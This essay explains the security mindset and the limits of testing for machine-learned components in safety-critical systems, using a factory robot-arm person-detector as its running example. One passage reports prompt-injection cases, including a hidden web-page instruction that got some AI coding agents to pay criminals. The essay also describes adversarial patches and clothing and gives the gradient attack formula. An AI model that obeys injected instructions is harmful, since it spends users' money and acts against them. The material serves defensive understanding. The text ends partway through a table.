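# The security mindset and the decision to deploy machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

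## Learned components, safety-critical systems and the decision to deploy

The security mindset is the habit of asking what could make a system fail and designing the system so that its safety depends on as few doubtful assumptions as possible. It comes from computer security, but engineers in other fields now have reason to adopt it, because cars, hospital scanners and factory machines increasingly contain components trained on data rather than explicitly programmed, and someone has to decide whether those components are fit to deploy.

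A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A person-detector is a standard example. People collect many photographs and draw a box around every person in them. A training program then adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its boxes match the hand-drawn ones as closely as possible.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or severely damage property or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists ventilators, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems, and the controls and safety lockouts of factory robots as examples. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below what society will tolerate in that setting, even though some risk remains. Risk combines how often harm happens with how bad it is. Regulators may express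 the tolerable level as a failure rate, and very low rates are hard to confirm by testing alone.

### An arm, a camera and a detector

A factory might use a robot arm to lift steel parts from a conveyor into a press. The arm is strong enough to kill a person, so a fence keeps people away from it, and opening the gate cuts the power. Workers have to go in several times a shift to clear jams, and each visit takes minutes, so the managers would like to replace the fence with a camera above the arm.

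The camera passes each picture to a trained person-detector, which returns a box around every person it finds and a score for how strongly the picture matches. When a box with a high enough score falls inside a zone marked on the floor, an ordinary controller stops the arm. If the detector mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, the arm stops unnecessarily and the factory loses a little production. Missing a person is much worse, because the arm keeps moving and could hit them.

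Everything in this arrangement except the detector is conventional engineering, so it is worth asking what the controller has that the detector lacks.

The controller's engineers work from a written specification, such as "when a box enters the zone, cut the power within a fifth of a second", and anybody can check the finished controller against it. The detector has no written specification because nobody knows how to describe what a person looks like in terms of pixels. Its specification, as the National Academies put it, is its set of training examples. That set is always incomplete, since no factory can photograph every worker in every posture, coat and light. Engineers therefore have to assume that a picture lying between two training pictures should get an answer between theirs. This often works, but sometimes training picks up the wrong regularity. One system for telling bears from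 dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. A detector trained on photographs from one factory could come to rely on hard hats in the same way, and it would still score very well on further photographs from that factory.

A reviewer can also read the controller's code line by line. Reading the detector's code is little help, because it is general-purpose arithmetic and the behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written for a working group that included Airbus, Renault and Thales, names this as one of two basic differences that matter for certification: data, rather than instructions, determines what a learned component does. The other is that learning is statistical, while classical software is essentially deterministic.

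Learned components are also harder to repair with confidence. If the arm stops late because the controller waits for three pictures in a row before acting, an engineer can find the line, change it, and work out what else depends on it. If the detector misses a man who is crouching, engineers can add photographs of crouching men and train it again, and the new detector may well find him. But retraining may have changed any of the numbers on which all its other answers depend, and nobody can point to the place where the error was fixed. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* recommends feeding errors back into training in this way, but notes that no such method can rule out further wrong predictions.

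Conventional software isn't inherently trustworthy either. Reviewers regularly miss errors in large programs, and *Safety*, another chapter of the same textbook, points out that accidents often happen when every part works as specified but the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw. Unlike with a learned component, though, an engineer at least knows what a correct part of the controller would be.

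### When the inputs change

An incomplete specification does the most damage when the images a detector receives after deployment differ from those it was trained on, a problem engineers call distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital that treats mostly military veterans or rural patients. Its error rate rises even though the system itself has not changed.

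The reason is that training reduces the total number of errors, and the easiest way to do that is to get the common cases right and accept more mistakes on the rare ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arm's detector misses 1 percent of workers in overalls and 20 percent of workers in shiny rain gear, and that rain gear appears in one test picture in a hundred. The overall miss rate is about 1.2 percent, which hides the much higher rate for rain gear. On a wet morning, when half the shift arrives in rain gear, the same detector misses more than one worker in ten.

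Clothing that keeps a car from detecting a pedestrian is a realistic worry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that crash-tests cars, drove three 2023 models at an adult-sized dummy in the dark, at 25 miles an hour, and varied what the dummy wore. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that two of the three cars did not slow at all when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs and joints, under any of the street lighting tried. Roadway workers wear strips like these so that drivers will notice them. The third car avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS could not say why the other two failed, and the test does not establish that gaps in training data, or even a learned component, caused the failures. The problem also appeared in a later round of tests by the American Automobile Association, in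 which the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

### The same weakness, by accident or on purpose

Although nobody designed those reflective strips to defeat a car, people have designed other clothes to defeat detectors. The usual division of labour in engineering starts to fail when people do this deliberately.

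Safety is protection from accidents, while security is protection from attackers, people who want the system to do something it should not. The two have separate specialists and standards. This separation is sensible for much conventional machinery, because the remedies for a worn brake have little in common with the remedies for a lock that a burglar can pick.

With a learned component they have a great deal in common. Write *f* for the detector and *x* for a picture of a worker that the detector gets right. The detector has a weakness near *x* if there is some change *δ*, slight enough that a human being would still see a worker, for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) comes out as "nobody there". *Safety* defines the absence of such weaknesses, called robustness, as a condition on the neighbourhood of *x*:

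for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

Here *d* measures how different two pictures are, and *ε* sets how large a difference the engineer cares about. The condition applies whatever causes the change, whether it is steam on the lens, a failing lamp, a new brand of vest or a saboteur with a printer. No useful detector meets the condition everywhere, because some pictures lie right beside the boundary between "person" and "nobody".

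The source of the change does affect how likely it is to hit a weakness. A chance change hits one about as often as the weakness comes up in ordinary life, whereas an attacker searches for weaknesses and needs only one. An adversarial input is one that a person or a search program has chosen because it makes a learned component err. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), an early experiment on person-detectors, shows how much more effective such an input can be than a random one. The experiment used a popular detector, with its internal numbers held fixed, and placed a square patch over each person in a set of photographs. A program then adjusted the patch's pixels step by step to lower the detector's score for there being any object present, while keeping the patterns smooth and the colours printable. The detector still found 87 percent of the people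 it had found without a patch when the patch was random noise, but only 26 percent when the patch was optimised. The optimised patch also worked on live video when it was printed about 40 centimetres across and held in the right place in front of the body, but it did not work well against detectors of a different design.

That detector is long out of date, but the weakness persists. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one printed shirt and one pair of printed trousers that hid two test wearers from an undefended detector in 96 percent of images, and from each of nine defended versions in more than 64 percent. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports clothing that has a similar effect but looks like ordinary camouflage.

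Whether the factory should care about attacks depends on its threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, what they can do and what they want. *Security and Privacy* uses the example of a picture-sharing site that has to screen out violent images. Teenagers trying to beat the filter for bragging rights will make many clumsy attempts. Hackers working for a state will be far fewer but patient and skilled, so the site needs different defences against them. For the arm, the threat model might plausibly include a worker on piece rates who is sick of the stoppages and has found that a certain jacket keeps the machine running. It probably would not include a foreign intelligence service. A threat model can reasonably list no attackers at all, and Thys and colleagues themselves thought attacks unlikely on a device that watches for elderly people falling. But even with no attackers, the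 factory must still protect the worker in the reflective vest, who walks towards the arm only to clear a jam.

It is fair to object that adversarial clothing is an academic exercise. *Security and Privacy* acknowledges that nearly all the sophisticated attacks on particular models have come from academics showing that they could be done. That is no longer true of attacks on language models, the learned components that read and write text. Their characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces this weakness to developers' habit of joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one prompt. They then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two, although current models enforce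 no such boundary.

In a 2026 case of indirect prompt injection, criminals put up a web page that looked like software documentation and included an instruction, hidden from human readers, for any AI coding agent to buy a three-dollar licence key to clear an error. The key was worthless, and the money went to the criminals. The security firm Zscaler sent its own test agent to the page, running it on 26 different models in turn, and the agent made the payment with four of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's scans of the public web found 32 percent more malicious pages of this kind in February 2026 than in November 2025, but that researchers had not yet found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

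The arm's detector reads no text, so prompt injections don't affect it directly, but they would matter if a factory let a language model set the arm's speed from emailed work orders. Researchers have already used text to control physical equipment on a small scale, by hiding instructions in calendar invitations that opened the windows and turned on the boiler in a real flat. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* dates this demonstration to August 2025.

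### Four possible answers

So the factory has a detector that works well on most pictures but fails on some that nobody can list. The factory has four options.

- It can deploy the detector. The fence comes down, and whether the arm stops for a person depends on the detector alone.
- It can deploy the detector behind a guard, a simpler and conventionally engineered part that checks or overrides it. A light beam across the approach to the arm, wired straight to the power supply, would cut the power whatever the detector returned.
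- It can deploy the detector in a restricted role, where its mistakes cannot injure anybody. The fence stays up, say, and the detector only counts how often people come near it.
- It can decide not to deploy, keep the fence and go on losing the minutes.

The last answer may be the responsible one for the arm, but elsewhere it can harm people. Earlier research by IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, even though it makes almost no difference on dark roads. A carmaker that refused to fit such a system until it had no blind spots would fail to prevent some daytime crashes in the meantime.

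The two cases differ because of what surrounds the detector. In the car, automatic braking backs up a driver who is supposed to stop anyway, so a pedestrian the detector misses is in roughly the same danger as before it was installed. In the factory, the detector replaces a fence that worked, so a worker it misses has no protection from the arm. The same detector, with the same error rate, could therefore be acceptable in the car and unacceptable in the factory. For the same reason, *Safety* argues that a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, since harm only arises once its output moves something or persuades somebody to act. A better score for the detector helps, but the decision to deploy also requires working out what must be true of the whole system, including the controller, the floor plan and the people who walk across it, before anyone may rely on the detector.

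## What the security mindset is

People in computer security routinely work out what has to be true before anyone relies on a system, and they call the frame of mind this takes the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Bruce Schneier writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid containing an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership later. Schneier's reaction was that he would do better to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. The proof depends on the assumption that people apply the liquid only to things they own, and anyone with a bottle can violate it.

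The essay was prompted by an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach this habit. His students wrote security reviews of ordinary things such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. One student had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant her surname. She asked whether anybody who knew a customer's surname could drive off in the car, whereas most owners would be glad of the quick service. For Schneier, noticing the question is the important part. An expert can settle afterwards whether the theft would work and whose insurance would pay.

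Several engineers among Schneier's readers objected that they think about failure all the time. One of them, commenting as vvpete, gave the example of a bolt joining two expensive castings. A lazy engineer picks the strongest bolt, but a better one may prefer a bolt that snaps before the casting does. Pat Cahalan, another commenter, answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He conceded that natural failures are often far more common, so in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to. Cahalan's reply is fair, but it makes the mindset depend on the presence of an enemy, and later writers made it less dependent on one.

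### Harmless failures

Schneier's essay opens with a toy ant farm that came without ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address. Schneier remarked that the company would post a tube of live ants to anyone the buyer named. This does no serious harm, but Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* that it still bothers security people because a clever attacker can sometimes combine several harmless failures into a harmful one.

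In his example, companies that did not want replies to their emails often sent them from a made-up address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive everything sent to it, including bounce messages, the automatic notices that an email has failed to arrive. Some of these included the original text, such as bank statements and site information about military bases in Iraq.

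Felten describes two ways the companies could have avoided this. The first, which "protects you if you're clever," was to think hard about what might arrive at the address and realise that some of it was sensitive. The second, which "always protects you," was to notice that they were sending replies to a place they knew nothing about, and stop, without working out whether it was dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, takes the lesson further in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). The piece is a dialogue between Coral, a security professional who speaks for him, and Amber, a philanthropist who has her doubts. When an input crashes a system, Coral worries less about the crash than about the designers' mistaken belief that nothing in that part of the program could bring the system down, because it means nobody knows what else that part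 might do. She says the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical hole.

An OpenBSD enthusiast corrected her in a note that a friend posted in the comments. OpenBSD deliberately crashes programs, for example when a program exceeds limits it declared at the start. A crash that the designers chose can be a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without causing harm. Only a crash they cannot explain is evidence that they have misunderstood something.

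The factory arm will have harmless failures too. Suppose the detector draws a box around an empty patch of floor and the arm stops. The production manager treats this as thirty seconds of lost production. An engineer with the security mindset concludes that the team is wrong about what the detector responds to, and that the next unexpected failure may be to miss a worker.

### The password file

Yudkowsky splits the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each. The harder one is distrusting one's own assumptions. His worked example is the file where a computer stores its users' passwords.

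A programmer who imagines a thief reading the file will first hide it in a part of the disk that only special code can reach. Security then depends on the assumption that nobody else can read that part of the disk. Coral distrusts this assumption because the special code runs less often than the rest, so it is more likely to contain bugs, and because there may be some way to get data off the disk without going through that code.

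The programmer's next idea is to encrypt the file. But the computer has to check a password at every login, so it must keep the decryption key somewhere, and the thief can look for that too. The programmer can hide the key in a second special place, which feels like progress because the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why the programmer doesn't go on to use seven keys in seven places.

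The reason is a matter of probability. Write *K*₁ for the event that the thief gets the first key, *K*₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of getting them all is

P(*K*₁) × P(*K*₂ | *K*₁) × … × P(*K*₇ | *K*₁, …, *K*₆)

where each factor after the first is the chance of getting one more key, given the keys already in hand. Say, to invent a figure, that the thief has one chance in ten of getting any single key. If the keys were seven separate problems, the chance of getting all of them would be one in ten million. But a thief who has found a way to read the disk directly can read every key on it. Each later factor is then close to one, and the whole product stays close to one in ten. Seven hiding places also need seven pieces of special code, and the bug that exposes the disk may be in one of them.

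Coral's solution is to stop storing passwords. A one-way hash is a function *h* that is easy to compute and that nobody knows how to run backwards. When a user chooses the password *p*, the computer stores *h*(*p*) and discards *p*. When somebody types *q* at the login, the computer calculates *h*(*q*) and lets them in if it equals *h*(*p*). A thief who reads the file learns *h*(*p*), but typing that in makes the computer calculate *h*(*h*(*p*)), which doesn't match. In all the earlier designs, the computer could produce the stored password, so a thief might trick it into doing so, but a computer that stores only the hash can't produce the password.

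Coral still keeps people out of the file, in case somebody secretly knows how to break the hash. She also adds a salt, a random string that the computer mixes into each password before hashing, so a thief has to attack each password separately.

Even with hashing, people with weak passwords still depend on the password file staying secret. A commenter on the dialogue called daozaich, who had worked as a security consultant, explained why. Without the file, a thief has to guess passwords through the login page, which can refuse rapid attempts. A password with 30 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to predict as 30 coin tosses, will often survive this. A thief who has the file can hash guesses on other machines as fast as they will run. Passwords below 45 bits are then cracked, and daozaich would not feel comfortable with anything below 80.

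The computer also still receives the password at every login, so a leak from its working memory would expose it. daozaich sketches a scheme in which the user's browser proves knowledge of the password without sending it. Like the previous change, this removes an assumption, here that the computer's memory won't leak the password.

### Selection, with or without an enemy

Amber finds it hard to see why a fault that almost never shows up should worry anybody. Coral answers with a calculation. Take a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. That is an enormous number of bad inputs, but as a share of the total it is

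10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300

Random testing will effectively never find the fault. A computer that tried a billion random inputs a second for the present age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^27 of them, and its chance of hitting a bad one would be below 10^−2273. But an attacker who understands the program can choose inputs deliberately and may need only a few tries. If the programmer set aside room for 256 characters and forgot to check the length, the attacker can send 300, and the extra characters will overwrite whatever the program stores next in memory.

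Yudkowsky made up the figure of 10^100, and many real faults are far more common. A programmer called Richard argued in a comment on Felten's post that over a few billion events chance is more devious than any human adversary. He is right about a fault that one event in a hundred million triggers. But the calculation still shows that you can't tell how easily someone could find a fault by searching from how rarely it occurs in random use. Thys and colleagues found the same gap between chance and search when they tried random and optimised patches on a person-detector.

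Coral attributes the difficulty to optimisation, correcting Amber's conclusion that it comes from facing a clever adversary. By optimisation she means any force that selects inputs or states for their results and so pushes the system into conditions its designers never imagined. Malice can create such a force, but so can an ordinary selection process. Suppose the factory's managers try five versions of the detector and keep the one that stops the arm least often, because they want fewer false alarms. A detector that misses people also stops the arm less often, so their method favours it, even though they intend no harm. Cahalan's distinction between unintelligent and deliberate failures does not cover this case. Yudkowsky cares about it mainly because he thinks training an AI system exerts the same sort of pressure, a claim that other researchers dispute.

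### One strong defence or many weak ones

Coral wants a primary defence that the designers expect to hold on its own, with others behind it in case they are wrong. She objects to relying on a series of weak defences, each of which might work. In her example, an amateur invents twenty ciphers and applies them one after another, believing that they can't all be breakable. An intern at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, would break the result in an afternoon. The amateur made the same kind of mistake twenty times, so the knowledge that breaks one cipher will probably break the rest. Extra layers can also make a system harder to understand and give an attacker more to work on.

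But redundancy can be sound. Another commenter on the dialogue, niconiconi, pointed to Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method of splitting a cryptographic key among several people. The key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1, and each person gets one point on the curve. Any *k* points determine the polynomial, but *k* − 1 points give no information about the key. A thief therefore has to rob *k* people, because robbing one doesn't help with robbing the next.

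Seven shares in seven safes in different cities can therefore be a very good defence, unlike seven keys on one disk. Before adding a second defence, engineers should ask whether whatever defeats the first would also defeat the second. For example, a second camera above the arm adds little protection on a wet morning if it feeds the same detector, because rain gear that hides a worker from one camera will probably hide that worker from the other.

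### Pessimism, red-teaming and precaution

The security mindset differs from pessimism because it gives an engineer a list of particular assumptions to check. A pessimist expects the arm to hurt somebody sooner or later, but that expectation alone gives her nothing to change. Some of the assumptions on the list also hold up when she checks them. Coral says that when an engineer asks whether she really believes one, the answer is sometimes yes.

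Red-teaming means getting people to attack a system before real attackers do. It is a good use of ordinary paranoia, but it finds holes one at a time. LessWrong's *Security Mindset*, an encyclopedia entry on the site where Yudkowsky posted his dialogues, notes that a designer could go on finding and patching holes forever. A secure system also needs an argument that it is secure. The argument should rest on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and its conclusion should be a guarantee worth having.

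The precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, is about whether to permit an activity. It usually holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delaying protective measures when an activity threatens serious harm. The security mindset is about how to design a system, and it can favour going ahead if somebody finds a design that stays safe even when the doubtful assumption is false. In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a second dialogue with the same characters, Coral even accepts releasing some software and fixing the bugs as they show up, provided it can't injure anybody, handles no money or valuable data, has no internet connection and has too few users for one of them to turn hostile.

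### Talent or method

Most of the second dialogue is about a company that fails those conditions. It is building drones to fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods at prices set by machine learning. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to think about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. Coral tells Amber, an investor in the company, that nobody can add security afterwards. Every part that an attacker can reach, and every part that interacts with those parts, has to be robust. Sending in an adviser would not help much, because the company needs a founder with the security mindset.

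She puts the odds against the company at a million to one. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still be roughly zero. The same fivefold gain would raise another project's chance from 15 percent to about 47 percent. The effects differ because the logistic curve of the title is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

Coral is gloomy because Yudkowsky thinks the deeper half of the security mindset is a distinct talent that even brilliant programmers may lack and nobody can fully put into words. John_Maxwell, who had recently taken a class in computer security, replied to the first dialogue that there is little evidence for this. He suspected that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. Exam scores in his class had formed a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two.

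Neither side has much evidence. An exam may reward students for remembering known attacks, and the combined scores of two equally large groups, each bell-shaped with the same spread, form a single hump unless the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Schneier also suspected that the mindset is harder to teach than any particular expertise, though he admired Kohno's attempt. The University of Washington's *CSE 484 / CSE M 584* still listed the security mindset among the course's topics in winter 2023, and Roesner and Kohno's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules* includes a science fiction assignment for practising it. *The security mindset*, by Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, cautiously defines the mindset as a way of thinking that some security professionals believe gives them an advantage, which leaves open whether it makes them better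 at the job.

If part of the skill is hard to describe, outsiders also have no way to check who has it. Coral more or less admits this when she worries that an ordinary paranoid could not tell a competent adviser from someone who merely sounds like one. A factory owner or a regulator would do no better, so "our engineers have the security mindset" can't count as a reason for taking down the fence.

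Commenters on the second dialogue also disputed Coral's claims about design. One cited PayPal, which succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, a problem its founders had not expected. The same commenter cited Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines so that a break-in to one does not easily spread. Its designers don't have to make every program robust. To a first approximation, they only have to get right the layer that keeps the machines apart. Somebody replied that the Qubes team had made security a main goal before writing any code, as Coral recommends. Both have a point, and Qubes is a better example of removing an assumption than anything in the story about the drones.

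The dispute over talent matters less when we look at designs instead of people. People may well differ only by degree, but whether a login system depends on a file staying secret is a yes-or-no question that a reviewer with no special talent can answer.

Yudkowsky suggests an exercise, although his character Coral says it probably won't work. The engineer writes down her reasons for believing that a system is safe, as neutral statements of fact, and asks herself whether she believes each one. "Nobody can guess the password" isn't enough, because it only restates what she hopes is true. Coral replaces it with the statements that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Fifty bits correspond to 2^50, or about 10^15, equally likely passwords, so a trillion tries would have about a one in a thousand chance of success. The limit of a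 trillion tries also needs to be justified. Coral supposes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow about 780 billion tries.

Anyone who reads the list can now spot a gap in it, even without any rare talent. The one-second limit applies only to guesses made through the login page. A thief with a copy of the hashed file can make guesses on other computers without that limit, so Coral's argument again depends on the file staying secret.

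Reduced to a design rule, the security mindset means writing down the facts on which the system's safety depends and, wherever one of them is doubtful, changing the design so that safety no longer depends on it.

For the arm, the list would include the claims that the camera is working, that the controller cuts the power within a fifth of a second, and that the detector returns a high enough score whenever a person is in the zone. The rule helps with the first claim. If the controller lets the arm move only while fresh pictures are arriving, the arm stops when the camera fails, so nobody has to assume that the camera always works. Yudkowsky recommends that systems generally wait for a "yes" before they act, so that their safety doesn't depend on somebody saying "no" in time. The entry about the detector is harder to deal with because no specification exists to check it against, so the managers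 will want to support it with the detector's test results.

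## Why good test results do not settle the question

Suppose the arm's engineers stage 3,000 visits, with workers in varied clothing and light, and the detector finds the person every time. The managers may well ask what more anybody could want before taking down the fence. The argument for keeping it has four premises:

1. A machine that can kill people must fail very rarely.
2. A test without failures only puts a ceiling on the failure rate, and lowering the ceiling takes a longer test.
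3. The ceiling applies only if later inputs arrive in the same way as the test inputs did.
4. In use, inputs drift away from the test inputs, or somebody chooses them.

If all four hold, good test results can't by themselves justify relying on the detector to protect a worker's life. Bad results can still rule the detector out, so the test is still necessary.

### How long a test would have to run

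Let *p* be the detector's true miss rate, the share of visits on which it fails to find the worker. If the visits are independent of one another, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a miss is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

which drops to 5 percent when *np* reaches about 3. Any miss rate above 3/*n* would therefore have spoiled the test at least 95 times in 100, and statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound. For the arm it is 3/3,000, or one visit in a thousand. If workers go in 3,000 times a year, a perfect score is compatible with three misses a year.

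The same formula works for hours of operation. The best-known target is civil aviation's requirement of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour, quoted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about one chance in ten of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To bring 3/*n* down to 10^−9, a single unit would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years for a thousand units running side by side.

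In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers testing a system that just met this target would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Engineers repair faults as they find them, but the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that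 between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer restarts the count of failure-free hours after each repair. Restarting is hard to avoid with a learned component, because retraining changes the detector and the old test results came from the previous version.

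Road deaths are more common than the failures these aviation targets cover, but testing for them is still impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, a death rate no worse than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring a rate like this to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Testing works well when harms are frequent and targets are modest. Reported injuries, for example, occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

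### Ways round the arithmetic

An engineer might start with good reasons for confidence and use the test only to confirm them. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much the test then contributes. For somebody who starts out knowing nothing, the chance that a system which has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one in eleven chance of surviving another 10,000. An engineer who wants to claim even odds of lasting a million hours after testing for 1,000 must more or less believe the claim before the test starts. For a conventional part, that belief can come from a well-understood theory, a simple design, or small changes to a version that has served for years, but most of these grounds are missing for the detector.

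A component may still be as reliable as its makers hope. Until a large outage in January 1990, the American telephone company Bell reportedly ran switches with complex software that were down for no more than three minutes a year. But people learned this from years of operation, whereas the factory has to decide about the fence beforehand.

Engineers can measure the reliability of some systems by testing. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test it at ten inputs a second, about 16 months of testing would meet their target. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their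 earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, when they had only shown how much evidence each claim needs. They wrote that cheap computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible, but that such tests leave doubt about the simulator and about whatever decides whether each answer was right.

Collecting pictures takes up most of the time needed to test the arm's detector, because a computer can process stored pictures much faster than workers walk past a camera. Lowering the bound to one miss in a million visits requires 3 million visits. At one picture per visit, a computer that processes a thousand pictures a second could run the detector on all of them in 50 minutes, but the factory would need a thousand years to record them. Filming each visit at 30 frames a second doesn't help much, since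 a coat that hides a man in one frame will probably hide him in the next. The engineers could generate artificial pictures instead, but the resulting bound would apply only to computer-generated people.

Regulators have long known about this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though the standard also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. *Design for Validation* recounts that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on computers to fly, even though the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the software.

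### Inputs the test did not sample

The argument so far depends on the test visits being a random sample of future visits. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a product's reliability is always specific to the environment it is used in, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. For example, the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

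To see why, sort the visits into kinds, such as visits in overalls, in rain gear or by someone crouching. Write *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the share of visits of each kind, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the detector's miss rate on each. Then

overall miss rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

A test measures this sum using the share of each kind of visit that occurred during the test. On a wet morning the shares are different, so the sum is too. If a kind of visit never came up in the test, its share was zero, so its miss rate could be as high as 100 percent without affecting the result.

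An attacker makes every visit the kind that the detector handles worst, so that kind's share becomes 1 and the sum equals the largest *p*. Engineers distinguish average-case performance, how well a component does on typical inputs, from worst-case performance, how badly it can do on the inputs it handles worst. The 3,000 staged visits give a bound on the average case but not the worst case, because a kind of visit can be as narrow as one particular jacket seen from one particular angle.

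### How a search finds the worst case

A training program measures the detector's error on a picture and works out, for each internal number, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. An attacker with a copy of the detector can turn this calculation round. He leaves the internal numbers alone and works out, for each colour value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. Then he moves every value slightly in the harmful direction and repeats. Writing *L* for the error and *α* for the size of the step, each round is

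*x* → *x* + *α* sign(∇*L*(*x*))

where ∇*L*(*x*), the gradient, is the list of slopes that describes how the error responds to each value. After each round he trims back any value that has moved further than the limit *ε* he has set himself, so that the picture still looks the same to a person.

Moving every value in a picture slightly in the direction that raises the error is far more effective than adding random noise. As a rough approximation, suppose that a picture has *d* values and that the error responds to each with the same slope *g*. Moving all of them by *ε* in the harmful direction raises the error by *dεg*. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the error by only √*d* × *εg*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen change has about 390 times the effect of the random one.

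An attacker without a copy of the detector can still query it. He submits a slightly altered picture, looks at the score that comes back, keeps the alterations that lowered it and tries again. This takes more attempts than working from a copy, but it needs no knowledge of the detector's internals.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures they classify correctly even under a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, an ordinarily trained classifier gets 94.78 percent right, but 0.00 percent when the attacks may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand categories, another ordinarily trained classifier falls from 76.52 percent to 0.00 percent when the attacks may shift values by half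 as much. Nobody could have predicted these drops from the ordinary scores.

### Where the defences stand

The main defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. The training program runs the attack on its own pictures as it goes, and teaches the classifier the right answer for each altered picture it finds. These are the highest robust accuracies that Croce and colleagues list:

| Benchmark | Largest shift per value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
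|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
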